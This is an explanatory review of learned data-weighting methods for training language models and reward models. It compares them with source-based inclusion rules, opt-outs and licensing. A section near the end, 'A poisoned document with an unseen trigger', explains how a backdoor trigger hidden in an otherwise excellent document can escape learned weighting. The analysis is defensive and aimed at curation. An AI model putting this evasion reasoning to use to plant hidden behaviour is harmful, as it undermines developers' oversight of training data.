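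Verma and colleagues also compared each synthetic trajectory's weight with its average distance to its ten nearest existing trajectories in the embedding space. Closer trajectories tended to get more weight, with correlations between weight and distance of −0.26 in Twenty Questions, −0.49 in Car Dealer and −0.10 in WebShop. Squaring these correlations shows that a linear relationship with distance accounts for about 7%, 24% and 1% of the variation in weight, so distance explains little of it except in Car Dealer.

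Resemblance to existing data is also an unreliable sign of usefulness. *OptimSyn* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared synthetic question-and-answer sets with validation data. Sets whose gradients were closer to those of the validation data produced better models, but closeness in embedding space often failed to predict improvement. Training on a synthetic answer about the right subject can still move the model's parameters in an unhelpful direction.

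In Car Dealer, adding synthetic data also changed the weights that BOOST's weighting method gave the existing trajectories. Compared with weighting the existing data alone, 88% of the high-weight trajectories kept a high weight, and 36.2% of the low-weight ones rose to a high weight. Verma and colleagues suggest that the synthetic data supplied context that revealed the value of the trajectories whose weights rose.

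A simpler explanation is that the weights are relative. A mediocre trajectory can be below the average of the existing data but above the average once poor synthetic conversations are added. Some of the changes could also be noise, and repeating the original training with a different random seed would show how many trajectories change category by chance. Whatever the cause, a low weight in one dataset is not a good reason to delete an example permanently.

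A single weight per trajectory also applies equally to the good and bad steps of a conversation that starts well and goes wrong later. Verma and colleagues suggest weighting individual steps as a natural extension. *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) addresses a similar problem with question-and-answer pairs. Reducing the weight of a pair because its answer is misleading also reduces the weight of a question that may have been useful. The method therefore generates several new answers to each question and weights them separately.

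### Learned weights for reward models

Driss and colleagues provide stronger evidence, and their data includes judgements by people. Each training example for their reward models consists of a prompt, two chatbot answers and a label for the preferred one. If the model gives them scores r₁ and r₂, with the preferred answer first, the loss is

−log(1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))))

The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded preference. A model that always gives both answers equal scores has a loss of log 2, or about 0.693.

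All seven members of the team work for companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Driss and Huh work at Hiddenweights, which sells automated training of AI systems, including data mixing and reward modelling, and Ilyas is its co-founder and chief scientist. The other four, including chief executive Angelopoulos, work at Arena, which collects people's preferences between chatbot answers and supplied most of the data. Arena also sells evaluations to AI developers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The main collection of human preferences is public, so outside researchers can repeat many of the experiments.

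The main training set has 155,577 preferences from Arena's users. In the hardest test, Driss and colleagues tuned the weights on 6,796 preferences about science, mathematics and code, and tested the model on another 6,796. Experts or automatic checks supplied the labels, so these preferences differed from the training data in both subject and origin. Ordinary training gave a test loss of 0.663, only slightly better than giving both answers the same score. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557, which raised the geometric mean of the model's probability for the preferred answer from 51.5% to 57.3%.

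In a separate comparison on the same data, learned weights had a test loss of 0.578. TRAK had 0.619, the best result among several methods that estimate each example's influence and keep the highest-scoring ones. Learned weights also beat the best of these methods on three other training sets, by 0.025 to 0.033. The exact size of the advantage is uncertain because the two results for learned weights, 0.557 and 0.578, differ by nearly as much as the smallest of these margins. But the improvement over ordinary training is several times larger.

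None of these baselines is a hand-written rule, such as the obvious one of keeping only the preferences about science, mathematics and code, or increasing their share. The validation set covers exactly those subjects, so some of the gain may come from learning to recognise the subject of a prompt.

### Bots and overfitting

Driss and colleagues also mixed human preferences with 10,000 examples that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users. These examples reduced performance under ordinary training, particularly when there was little human data. Learned weights restored performance in almost all cases, and the weights of the flagged examples gradually fell during training even though the algorithm had no access to the flags.

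Arena had already identified these examples, so a source filter could have removed them with no extra work. The result is more relevant to abuse that nobody has flagged. It suggests that learned weights can compensate for gaps in a source filter, although bots that escape detection may be harder to recognise than those Arena caught.

In the bot experiments, the validation set was 3,000 preferences on sophisticated, specialised prompts from Arena's users. Driss and colleagues report notable overfitting to this set with three of the larger training sets (155,577, 110,000 and 70,000 examples). On the largest, the first few weight updates lowered the test loss, but later ones only improved the fit to the validation set. On the science, mathematics and code data, test loss kept falling almost throughout. The validation set for those data was more than twice as large and differed more from the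 training data, so changing the weights could help more.

To limit overfitting, they decided when to stop training using the loss on a separate set of 100 examples, which is a noisy signal because the set is so small. The test set for specialised prompts is also small, with 547 examples. If the loss has a standard deviation of 0.5 across examples, its average has a standard error of about 0.02, so small improvements on this test are weak evidence by themselves.

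### Combining human and Gemini labels

In the most direct test of a source rule, Driss and colleagues used 45,000 pairs of answers labeled by people and another 110,000 pairs labeled by Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model. On pairs with both kinds of label, Gemini agreed with the human label 68% of the time. People often disagree about which answer is better, so the other 32% were not necessarily errors by Gemini.

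With ordinary training, the human labels alone gave the lowest test loss, Gemini's labels alone did poorly, and the combination came in between. A developer who compared these three options would have dropped Gemini as a source. With learned weights, the test loss from Gemini's labels alone was much closer to that from the human labels, and the combination did better than either source alone.

This shows how a source filter can discard useful data. Gemini's labels did harm when every example had equal weight, but some of them helped once the algorithm could reduce the weight of others. Whether to include the source therefore depended on whether the developer could account for differences among its examples.

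However, the experiment doesn't show that the developer needs a weight for every example. Gemini supplied 71% of the unweighted mix, so its labels had more total influence than the human ones. Giving all of Gemini's labels one reduced weight, tuned on the validation set, might have captured part of the gain, but the experiment didn't include this comparison. The curves for the combined data also showed some signs of overfitting, though the weights still improved the test loss.

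### Using target data for training or for weighting

A developer who has examples from the target domain can also train on them directly. Unlike the comparison of BOOST with unweighted training, the experiments by Driss and colleagues include this alternative. They started with 33,000 general preferences and added between about 1,700 and 6,796 preferences about science, mathematics and code. They used these additional examples in three ways:

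- put all of them in the training set and use no learned weights
- use all of them as a validation set for learning weights
- use 250 of them as the validation set and put the rest in the training set

The last option gave the lowest test loss for every amount of target data. With the largest amount, it trained on 6,546 target examples and held back fewer than 4%. Learned weights therefore worked best as an addition to training on target data. Only 250 validation examples were needed to learn more than 33,000 weights, which is encouraging for developers with little data to spare.

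Driss and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation based on linear regression. In their setup, half of the labels in a large training set are correct, and the rest have a small error linked to an irrelevant feature. Adding more data of the same kind doesn't remove the error from the trained model. Fine-tuning on a few correct target examples removes only part of it, because there are too few to determine all the parameters. But using those examples to choose the best subset of the large training set makes the error disappear as that set grows, because recognising a good model can take fewer examples than training one.

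The proof assumes an algorithm that finds the best subset of a given size, which no practical algorithm can guarantee. In the same setting, the error remaining after fine-tuning shrinks roughly with the square of the number of target examples once there are many. The theory therefore predicts a clear advantage with a handful of target examples and a much smaller one with thousands.

### Reusing weights for larger models and new data

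Most of these experiments used a reward model with half a billion parameters. To test whether the weights would work for larger models, Driss and colleagues learned them with this model, on 45,000 human preferences and 5,000 from the target domain, then used them to train models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each had a lower test loss than a model of the same size trained without weights. Training the larger models requires no further hypergradients, so the computation for learning the weights doesn't grow with the size of the final model.

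They also replaced the separate weights for roughly 45,000 examples with a simple weighting function. An embedding model turns the prompt and the two answers into 4,608 numbers. The function multiplies each number by a learned coefficient, adds the results and converts the sum into a non-negative weight. It performed about as well as the separate weights, with about a tenth as many values to learn. Much of the useful variation in the weights was therefore predictable from the content of the examples.

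The function can also weight new data. Driss and colleagues learned it on the smaller dataset, then applied it to all 155,577 human preferences, most of which they had not used to learn it. The weights again improved reward models of every size tested. A developer who keeps collecting preferences could use the same function on each new batch, but would need to check it again if the kind of data changed.

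### Choosing weights for a different goal

The outer problem can use a different loss from the one used in training. Driss and colleagues wanted reward models that could rank chatbots. They averaged the scores that a reward model gave to each chatbot's answers, ranked the chatbots by these averages and compared the result with a ranking based on people's preferences. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

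A rank changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. They replaced it with a smooth approximation. The rank of chatbot i is 1 plus the number of chatbots with a higher average score u. In place of counting each of those as 1 and the rest as 0, the approximation adds

1 / (1 + exp(−(uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ))

for every other chatbot j. This is close to 1 when j scores much higher and close to 0 when it scores much lower. A smaller τ makes the approximation closer to the true rank.

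| Loss used to train the reward model | Goal used to learn the weights | Rank correlation | Average error in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | None | 0.541 | 7.91 |
| Preferences | Preferences | 0.565 | 7.67 |
| Ranking | None | 0.325 | 9.05 |
| Preferences | Ranking | 0.625 | 7.31 |

Training directly on the ranking goal gave the worst result, while using the same goal to choose weights for ordinary preference training gave the best. This is probably because individual preferences contain detailed information about good and bad answers, whereas the ranking is a single summary that the model can fit in many ways. With learned weights, the model still learns from preferences, and the ranking only determines how much each one counts.

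The advantage also appeared for chatbots that were not used to learn the weights. Driss and colleagues repeated the test nine times, each time holding out different chatbots. The median correlation was 0.83 with ordinary training, 0.88 with weights tuned on preferences and 0.95 with weights tuned on the ranking.

A weighting function learned on 50,000 preferences and applied to 92,000 also worked here, raising the correlation from 0.648 to 0.915, almost as high as the 0.925 from free weights. However, these tests measure only how well a reward model ranks chatbots. A model that does this well could still misjudge individual answers, which matters more if developers use it to train a chatbot.

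## What a learned weight says about an example's value

If a search gives one document ten times the weight of another, a developer might buy more text like the first, or delete low-weight documents for good. Both decisions assume that a higher weight means a more valuable document, which depends on several further claims. The search must have come close to the best weights, and other equally good weightings must also give the first document more weight. The size of a weight must reflect how much the document contributes, and that contribution must carry over to the model and purpose the developer has in mind. Whether these claims are enough also depends on what "valuable" means.

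### Three measures of value

An example's utility is how much its presence in training changes a stated measure of the model's performance, such as validation loss. There are three common ways to make this precise:

- **Removal:** train with the example and without it, and compare the two validation losses.
- **A tiny increase in weight:** calculate how fast validation loss falls as the example's weight rises. This is the hypergradient with its sign reversed. When the calculation uses the implicit formula at equal weights, researchers call it an influence function.
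- **The Shapley value:** average the example's effect over all the subsets of the other examples that it could join.

Lloyd Shapley devised the third measure in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou applied it to training data in 2019 and called the method Data Shapley. Write U(S) for the performance of a model trained on the subset S. For n examples, the value of example i is

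(1/n) × sum over k = 0, …, n − 1 of the average of [U(S plus i) − U(S)] over all subsets S of k other examples

An equivalent procedure adds the examples to the training set one at a time in random order, measures how much performance improves when example i is added, and averages that improvement over all orders. The values of all the examples add up to the total improvement from the dataset. An exact calculation requires training a model on each of the 2ⁿ subsets, so practical versions sample a limited number of orders.

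### Two copies of the same example

The three measures can disagree sharply when examples duplicate one another. Suppose the model is a single number θ, both training points are at 1, and so is the validation value. The loss at a point x is ½(θ − x)², and a small penalty of 0.05θ² pulls θ towards zero. The trained model is then

θ = (w₁ + w₂) / (w₁ + w₂ + 0.1)

With a weight of 1 on each copy, θ is 0.952 and the validation loss is 0.0011. With only one copy, θ is 0.909 and the loss is 0.0041. With neither, θ is 0 and the loss is 0.5.

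| Measure | Value of each copy | Sum for both copies |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0.0030 | 0.0060 |
| Tiny increase in weight | 0.0011 | 0.0022 |
| Shapley value | 0.249 | 0.499 |

Removing both copies raises the loss by 0.499, about 80 times the sum of their two removal values. Each copy has a removal value near zero because the other provides almost the same benefit. The Shapley value splits the full benefit equally between them. The removal value is the right measure for deciding whether to delete one copy, but a developer who deleted every example with a low removal value would delete both copies and lose that benefit.

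The learned weights cannot show how much each duplicate is worth, because the validation loss depends only on w₁ + w₂. If the weights must sum to 2, then (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0.1, 1.9) all produce the same model, and a search could stop at any of them. With (2, 0), the copy with zero weight is identical to the copy with all the weight. Duplicates are an extreme case of the non-uniqueness in the three-point example.

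### What the size of a weight measures

If the search finds the best weights that sum to 1, every example with positive weight has the same hypergradient. An example with a weight of 0.3 and one with a weight of 0.001 therefore have equal value, as measured by the effect of a tiny increase in weight. Similarly, a household that spends its money well spends far more on rent than on salt, but an extra pound would do about as much good on either.

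In practice, searches usually stop earlier, and what a weight means then depends on the update rule. Under mirror descent, the logarithm of the ratio between two weights is proportional to the difference between their summed hypergradients, so a high weight reflects a running total of estimated benefit. In their comparison with other selection methods, Driss and colleagues used only the sign of each hypergradient and moved the weight by 0.1. After ten training runs with one update each, a preference that helped slightly every time has a weight of 2, while one that helped greatly in six runs and did slight harm in four has a weight of 1.2. This rule gives more weight to consistent help than to larger but less consistent help.

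The strongest theoretical support for treating a learned weight as a measure of an example's value is a theorem by Xiao and Chen. It shows that when a model can fit its data perfectly, only useful examples get positive weight. But their definition of useful includes a sentence that every good model already predicts perfectly, even if removing it changes nothing. The theorem also doesn't establish what the size of a weight means, and it excludes duplicates by assuming that each example has a model that fits it perfectly but doesn't fit any other training example.

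Learned weights can be good at identifying severely damaged examples. Calian and colleagues replaced some, all or none of the tokens in each training sequence with random ones, and DataRater's weights matched the level of damage more closely as it learned. In the linear regression that Driss and colleagues study, about half the training labels are wrong. As the errors grow without limit, the best subset of a fixed size leaves out every wrong label with high probability, which is at least 1 − e⁻²⁰ for 400 examples chosen from 1,000.

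That subset holds only 400 examples, so it also leaves out about 100 of the roughly 500 with correct labels. In this setting, selection is excellent evidence that a label is correct, but exclusion is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

### Searches for a known source ratio

To test whether a search finds the right weights, researchers can build a dataset whose intended weights are known. Masiha and colleagues did this in their two GPT-2 experiments. In the test with clean and corrupted instructions, the clean source should get all the weight, and in the test with two languages, Chinese should get 60%. The rows for two candidates show their own method.

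| Task | Method | Weight on clean or Chinese data | Validation loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and corrupted | ScaleBiO | 92.2% | 2.336 | 2.443 |
| | One candidate | 93.0% | 2.427 | 2.454 |
| | Two candidates | 96.2% | 2.403 | 2.437 |
| Chinese and English | ScaleBiO | 62.3% | 2.339 | 2.371 |
| | One candidate | 54.0% | 2.327 | 2.307 |
| | Two candidates | 51.4% | 2.323 | 2.298 |

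The weights with the lowest validation loss were not the closest to the intended ratio in either task. In the language task, weights with lower validation loss were always further from 60%.

ScaleBiO's low validation loss in the first task probably comes from training on the validation data. In the second task, 60% may not be the best share, because the model learns from limited data. Training each method's model at a fixed 60:40 ratio would help separate the effect of the weights from that of the training method, but the comparison does not include such a run. A low validation loss alone does not show that a search has found the right weights, even when there are only two to learn.

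### How weights change with the search, the model and the target

Masiha and colleagues also learned weights for ten sources of mathematics, coding and general instructions. The next table shows which source had the largest weight for Qwen-2-7B after searches of different lengths. Magicoder is a collection of coding instructions, and the other two sources in the table are collections of mathematics problems.

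| Search time | ScaleBiO | Four candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | Magicoder, 84.8% | MathInstruct, 99.3% |
| 9 hours | MathInstruct, 99.6% | DART-Math, 94.0% |
| 15 hours | Magicoder, 98.0% | DART-Math, 82.8% |
| 21 hours | Magicoder, 97.8% | DART-Math, 83.0% |

Learned weights don't seem to be a reliable measure of a source's value. In the four-candidate search, MathInstruct had almost all the weight after three hours but only 5.6% after nine. Some of this change may reflect a real change in value, because the model keeps training during the search and a source can stop helping once the model has learned what it can from it. But ScaleBiO's shift from Magicoder to MathInstruct and back looks more like instability.

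The source with the most weight also varied between models. With four candidate sources, MathInstruct got 90.2% of the weight for Llama-3-8B and 94.1% for Gemma-2-9B, but DART-Math got the most in Qwen-2-7B's main run. The model may not be the only cause, since the search times and some of the learning rates also differed.

In the same experiments, accuracy varied widely even when the weights were nearly identical. Five of the Qwen-2-7B searches ended with at least 99% of the weight on MathInstruct. The final fine-tuning procedure was the same for all five, with 20,000 sampled examples, yet accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 68.5% to 75.7%. The remaining 1% of the weight can hardly explain a gap of seven percentage points. One possible cause is chance differences in which MathInstruct examples were sampled. A gain of a few points in a single run is therefore weak evidence that one set of source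 weights is better than another.

The target can change which examples deserve weight even when every training label is correct. Driss and colleagues prove this for a linear regression with two informative features. If one feature hardly varies in the target data, selecting only training examples in which both features have the same sign makes the test error approach zero as the dataset grows, even though the excluded examples have nothing wrong with them. If both features vary equally in the target data, no selection of that size does better in the limit than training on everything and then fine-tuning.

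An example's weight also depends on the other training data. When Verma and colleagues added synthetic conversations, more than a third of the existing conversations with low weights moved to a high weight. Judging a conversation by itself can therefore be a poor guide to how useful it is. In an expanded version of their study, they had Claude Opus 4.8 identify low-quality synthetic conversations and used its judgements as weights. In Car Dealer with Monte Carlo regression and little data, these weights gave a reward of 19.9, compared with 31.1 for the unweighted mix and 40.9 for BOOST.

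### When the highest-scoring examples make a bad training set

Data-attribution methods score each example by its estimated effect on the trained model. Driss and colleagues compared learned weights with three of them: approximate influence functions, TracIn and TRAK. TracIn adds up one-step effects at several saved points in training. TRAK compresses each example's gradient into a short list of numbers, 1,024 in this experiment, by random projection. Its score for example i is

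qᵢ · (QᵀQ + λI)⁻¹q_target

Here qᵢ is the compressed gradient of example i, each row of Q is one such gradient, q_target is the compressed gradient of the validation loss, and λ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. The formula resembles the implicit one but uses a small matrix of gradient products in place of the Hessian.

For each method, reward models were trained on the highest-scoring human preferences, with science, mathematics and code as the target. In the full pool, people preferred the shorter answer in 40.3% of pairs.

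| Method | Shorter answer preferred, top 10% | Test loss, top 10% | Test loss, top 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 80.6% | 1.739 | 0.643 |
| Influence functions | 57.2% | 1.764 | 0.627 |
| TRAK | 45.3% | 1.023 | 0.619 |

Dropping the lowest-scoring tenth improved on ordinary training with all three methods. Keeping only the highest-scoring tenth did worse than a model that always gives both answers the same score, which has a loss of 0.693. Driss and colleagues repeated the kept examples to hold the number of training steps constant, so overfitting may have contributed. But the scores estimate the effect of a small change while all the other examples are present, so they don't predict how well a tenth of the data would work alone. Similarly, the removal values for the two copies didn't show how much deleting both would hurt.

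The counts in the paper's appendix show that as selection became more aggressive, the kept pairs increasingly favoured the shorter answer, especially with TracIn. According to the main text, aggressive selection favoured longer responses. Either way, a reward model could learn to use length as a shortcut. Length probably doesn't fully explain the high losses, because influence functions had a much smaller skew than TracIn but a slightly higher loss. The counts come from one seed and do not cover the learned weights, which could have a similar bias. Comparing the lengths of high-weight and low-weight answers would be an easy way to check.

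### Checks before treating weights as values

Four checks would make it more reasonable to treat learned weights as measures of their examples' value. The table shows which of these checks each study's main experiments included.

| Study | Same weights across seeds | Fresh training with frozen weights | Shuffle within sources | Transfer to another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calian and colleagues | No | Yes, after dropping low-rated text | No | Yes, from 400 million parameters to between 50 million and 1 billion |
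| Driss and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes, from 0.5 billion parameters to between 1.5 and 7 billion |
| Masiha and colleagues | No | Yes, with source weights | Not applicable | No |
| Verma and colleagues | No | No | No | No |

**Agreement across random seeds.** A developer can learn the weights twice, with different random seeds, and check whether the same examples get high weights. Driss and colleagues used three seeds in one comparison but reported only the resulting losses, which can be similar even when the weights differ. Weights with low agreement may still be usable, because averaging them over several runs reduces noise. If the weights from single runs have a correlation of 0.2, the averages of two separate sets of ten runs should have a correlation of about 0.71. High agreement could still come from quirks of the validation set that the runs share, so it helps to vary that set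 too.

Training a new model from scratch with the final weights held fixed removes the influence of earlier weightings and, in penalty methods, of direct training on the validation examples. An improvement then shows that the weights work as a set, but not that each weight measures its example's value.

Shuffling weights within each source tests whether weights for individual examples do more than set a mixing ratio between sources. For a mix of human and Gemini labels, the developer would randomly reassign the human examples' weights among themselves, do the same for the Gemini examples, and train a fresh model. Each source keeps its total weight and its spread of weights, but the weights are no longer tied to particular examples. If the model does as well as one trained with the original weights, those weights were useful only as a mixing ratio. Shuffling only among examples that share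 both a source and a topic would show whether the weights do more than favour certain topics.

The closest published result is in the expanded BOOST study, which adds a baseline that learns one weight for the existing conversations and one for the synthetic ones. BOOST outperformed this baseline in five of the six low-data settings. In Twenty Questions with Monte Carlo regression, for example, the reward was 1.01 without weights, 2.80 with source weights and 3.46 with BOOST. Source weights achieved more than half of BOOST's improvement over the unweighted mix in five settings, including one where they slightly outperformed BOOST. Verma and colleagues attribute BOOST's remaining gains to weighting individual conversations. That is plausible, but if the source-weight results are about as noisy as BOOST's, the difference between the two methods exceeds two standard errors only in the Twenty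 Questions setting above.

**Transfer to another model.** Weights that help only the model that produced them may reflect the peculiarities of one training run. The two successful transfers in the table are encouraging, but each stayed within one family of models (Qwen2.5 for Driss and colleagues, Chinchilla-style models for Calian and colleagues). A model from another family may have learned from different text, so an example that is useful to one model could be redundant for the other. Even successful transfer could come entirely from a better balance of sources or topics. A more demanding test would be to train a model from another family twice, once with the original weights and once with the shuffled ones, and see whether the original weights do better.

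## Arguments for and against replacing source rules with learned weights

Even a weight that passes all four checks measures only an example's effect on validation loss. Whether that effect should decide what goes into training is a further question. Calian and colleagues argue that people should specify what they want at the end of training, for instance as a validation loss, and leave the choice of data to an algorithm. Written out as premises, the case for replacing source rules is:

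1. The developer's aim is good performance, as the validation set measures it.
2. Examples from the same source differ in how much they help.
3. Learned weights detect those differences.
4. The gain is worth more than the cost of learning the weights.

### Whether validation performance is the whole aim

Developers usually have aims that their validation set does not cover, including some for later stages of development. Chen, Miao and colleagues warn that pretraining on too much text from narrow or biased sources may make later safety tuning harder, and a validation loss measured during pretraining would not show this. Other aims include complying with the law and respecting the consent of the people who wrote the text.

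A defender of learned weights can reply that the developer should widen the outer objective, which doesn't need to have a gradient. Calian and colleagues also tried benchmark accuracy as the objective, estimating the hypergradient from the results of random changes to the weighting function.

This reply works for any problem a developer can observe by running the model, but not for complaints about how the developer obtained the data, because a model trained on stolen text could give the same answers as one trained on licensed text.

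### Whether usefulness varies within sources

The second premise has good support for web text and machine-generated data. DataRater gave very low scores to some documents in most parts of the Pile, and BOOST's weights for existing and synthetic conversations overlapped.

However, examples within a source differ partly in topic and format. Weighting groups of examples by topic and format can capture these differences with less risk of overfitting the validation set than learning a separate weight for each example. Variation within a source therefore shows that a source is often too coarse a unit, but not that each example should have its own weight.

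### Whether learned weights detect the differences

Wan and colleagues cite several studies in which sophisticated selection methods often failed to beat random selection consistently across settings. In another study they cite, methods that had looked effective were rarely the best choice once their compute was taken into account. These findings cover many kinds of selection, and Wan and colleagues see them as a reason to improve bilevel methods. Their method builds the compute budget into the inner problem, and they report gains of up to 14.42% over their baselines.

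The reward-model experiments by Driss and colleagues are a stronger reply, because training with learned weights clearly beat both ordinary training and several other selection methods on new data. Learned weights can also be used to find badly corrupted text. There is less evidence that they capture subtler differences between examples from the same source, because none of the main studies tested whether performance fell when the weights were shuffled within each source.

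### Whether the gain exceeds the cost

Training DataRater's weighting function takes more than half the compute needed to train a single billion-parameter model. The developer also has to build a validation set that represents the target and keep a separate test set, and may have to repeat the search when the data or the target changes. Chen, Miao and colleagues list poor transfer across data domains, objectives, models and validation sets among the main unsolved problems of learned mixing ratios.

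The standard reply is that a developer can spread the computation needed to learn the weights over many models. That is reasonable for a company that trains repeatedly on the same large, messy collection, but less so for someone who fine-tunes one model once. A fair comparison would also give the source-based alternative the same compute budget, which might be enough to try a dozen mixing ratios.

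Even if all four premises hold, they justify replacing only source rules based on predictions of the data's usefulness. For example, a developer may leave out a forum because its posts are usually poor, and better measurements can show that this prediction was wrong. But if the developer leaves out a publisher because it refused permission, no measurement of the model can show that the decision was wrong, since it didn't depend on usefulness.

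### Permissions and prohibitions in real training sets

Several recent training sets exclude text for reasons unrelated to performance. *Apertus* (2025) describes the data for two open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, each trained on 15 trillion tokens. As with Apertus 1.5, the team applied current robots.txt opt-outs to older crawls, in this case going back to 2013. It checked for opt-outs in the million English and million non-English domains that supplied the most text. For code, it used only permissively licensed collections.

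The Apertus team also replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers in ordinary text with markers. In nine languages, it removed the 5% of web documents that a classifier rated most toxic. Both rules depend on the text itself, so a prohibition doesn't have to be based on source.

Other teams start from a list of permitted sources. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) describes 154.56 billion tokens of German text from 41 sources with verifiable open licences. Quality filters then apply only to that text. *The Common Pile v0.1* collects eight terabytes from 30 sources, and its team concludes that openly licensed and public-domain text is enough to train capable models.

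The loss in performance from excluding sources can be small. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* compares 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens with and without pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. Average accuracy on ten general tests was 42.5% with those pages and 42.8% without them. It was 42.6% when the sites of 1,158 news publishers were also removed.

Source rules also have practical advantages. Checking a web address against a list takes almost no computation, and a crawler can do it before downloading the page. A learned weight requires a copy of the text and at least one pass through a model, so a developer can't compute a weight for a forbidden document without using that document.

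Outsiders can also check source rules more easily than learned weights. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, recommends that developers name their major public sources and their crawler, and explain how websites can opt out. With that information, a publisher can check whether the stated policy covers its pages. With access to a learned scorer, the publisher could reproduce a page's score but couldn't tell from it whether the developer had permission to use the page.

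Source rules depend on accurate labels, however. *Dynaword* (2025) notes that some datasets published under permissive licences contain copyrighted text, and that some licences cover only the packaging and annotations. Source rules can also miss copies on other sites. In the opt-out study, the share of documents containing a 50-word passage from the *New York Times* website fell only from 0.354% to 0.267% after filtering, and many of the remaining matches were republished articles. Learned weights would not solve this either, because a copied article is as useful for training as the original, so removing copies requires searching for matching text.

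### Stolen medical records

Learned weights can favor data that a developer has no right to use. Suppose hackers publish a hospital's patient records and a web crawl collects them. A developer building a medical model then tunes the data weights to lower validation loss on clinical questions. The records are detailed and realistic, so training on them may lower that loss. If it does, the algorithm gives them a high weight, which correctly reflects their usefulness for the task.

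The opt-out study tested a related case, medical websites that barred crawlers rather than private records. Adding their pages near the end of a run of 1.7 trillion tokens raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, from 61.4% to 63.0%. Adding barred news or science pages changed accuracy by only 0.2 points. In a shorter run of 100 billion tokens, the medical pages did not help.

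A developer could discourage the use of stolen records by adding a penalty to the outer objective, such as λ times the total weight on those records, but a large enough improvement in validation loss can outweigh the penalty. A prohibition instead requires wᵢ = 0 for every stolen record, whatever the effect on performance. Both approaches need a list of the stolen records, and a developer who has that list can simply delete them before training.

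Penalizing the model for repeating patients' details would reduce leaks, but it would not make using the records legitimate, since a developer can exploit stolen data without revealing any of it.

How much a prohibition hurts performance depends on what other data is available. In the three-point example, a rule that bars the point at 2 does not raise the loss, because the points at 1 and 5 can still balance each other. If the rule also bars the point at 1, only the point at 5 is left and the loss rises to 4.5. The opt-out results fit this pattern. Other websites seem to have supplied most of the general knowledge in the barred pages, but less of the medical knowledge.

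### A poisoned document with an unseen trigger

Data poisoning means planting text in a training set to make the model misbehave. Often the misbehaviour appears only after a trigger, such as an odd phrase that ordinary users never type. Wu cites a study in which poisoning 0.001% of the data, equivalent to ten documents in a million of similar length, reliably compromised a model's outputs while its scores on standard benchmarks held up.

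A model with two parameters shows why learned weights may miss such a document. One parameter, θ, controls predictions on ordinary text, and the other, φ, controls the response to the trigger. The trigger never occurs in the validation set, so the validation gradient is (v, 0). Suppose that the training loss has curvature h in θ and that the two parameters don't interact. If the poisoned document's gradient is (a, b), the implicit formula gives

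hypergradient = −a × v / h

The harmful part of the gradient, b, does not affect the weight, however large it is. An attacker who hides the trigger in an excellent article can therefore get the same weight the article would receive without it. In a real network, however, the parameters interact, so the poison may slightly disturb ordinary predictions and leave a weak signal. The bot data in the reward-model experiments lost weight because it harmed ordinary performance, and a careful attacker would avoid such harm.

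Validation examples that contain the trigger and a correct response would give the algorithm a signal, but the developer would need to know the trigger. A developer can write a source rule without knowing it. A rule that admits only vetted sites blocks poison posted anywhere else, along with a great deal of harmless text, but it offers no protection if the attacker can edit a page on a vetted site. Under either approach, developers concerned about this threat need to search separately for planted text and hidden behaviour.

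### Bias inherited from the validation set

Calian and colleagues acknowledge that DataRater can amplify biases in its validation data. If that data underrepresents a group of people or a point of view, the weighting function may give related text low weight. They recommend auditing the objective and the resulting dataset before release, and warn that someone could deliberately choose an objective that produces harmful capabilities.

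Filtering by learned weight can make the bias worse than weighting would. Suppose text in a dialect makes up 5% of the training data and 1% of the validation data, and the two sets are otherwise alike. The density ratio gives each dialect document a weight of 0.2 and every other document a weight of about 1.04, which reduces the dialect to 1% of the total weight. If the developer then keeps only the highest-weighted half of the documents, no dialect documents remain.

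Source rules have biases too. In the opt-out study, honouring robots.txt reduced the share of news articles and of science and technology pages and raised the share of personal blogs. These biases are easier to find than those of a learned filter, because a developer can spot a missing source by reading a list, whereas a learned filter can remove part of every source. Reporting validation loss separately for each dialect or group would reveal some of these partial removals, provided the validation set contains enough examples of each.

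### SEAL and safety as the outer objective

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, especially if the new data contains harmful answers. *SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by changing the outer problem. It learns a weight for every fine-tuning example to minimise the trained model's loss on a set of safe answers. One intended use is for a company that lets customers fine-tune its model on their own data.

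SEAL learns the weights with much the same two-copy penalty method as ScaleBiO, using the safe answers as validation data. The developer then keeps the highest-ranked examples, usually 80%, and fine-tunes a model on them, weighting each one equally.

To save memory, the experiments left out the copy that trains only on the weighted data, on the assumption that a large model could fit every example almost perfectly. The other copy's loss alone then determines how much an example's weight falls. This version can therefore fail to distinguish a harmful answer from a harmless one that is hard to predict. With two copies, both would have a high loss on the hard answer, so comparing their losses would reduce the example's weight less.

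The main test used RedOrca, which combines 90,000 ordinary instructions from the SlimOrca dataset with 22,000 potentially unsafe exchanges from Anthropic's red-teaming data, in which people try to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of a baseline model fine-tuned on all of RedOrca. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model to the baseline, so 50% means no difference.

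| Data used to fine-tune Llama-3-8B | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness test | Ordinary instructions | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 80% | 50.8% | 50.8% | 56.3% |
| All of RedOrca plus a few safety examples | 58.0% | 54.2% | 64.5% |
| SEAL's 80% | 60.2% | 53.9% | 69.3% |
| SEAL's 80% plus a few safety examples | 67.2% | 53.9% | 77.3% |

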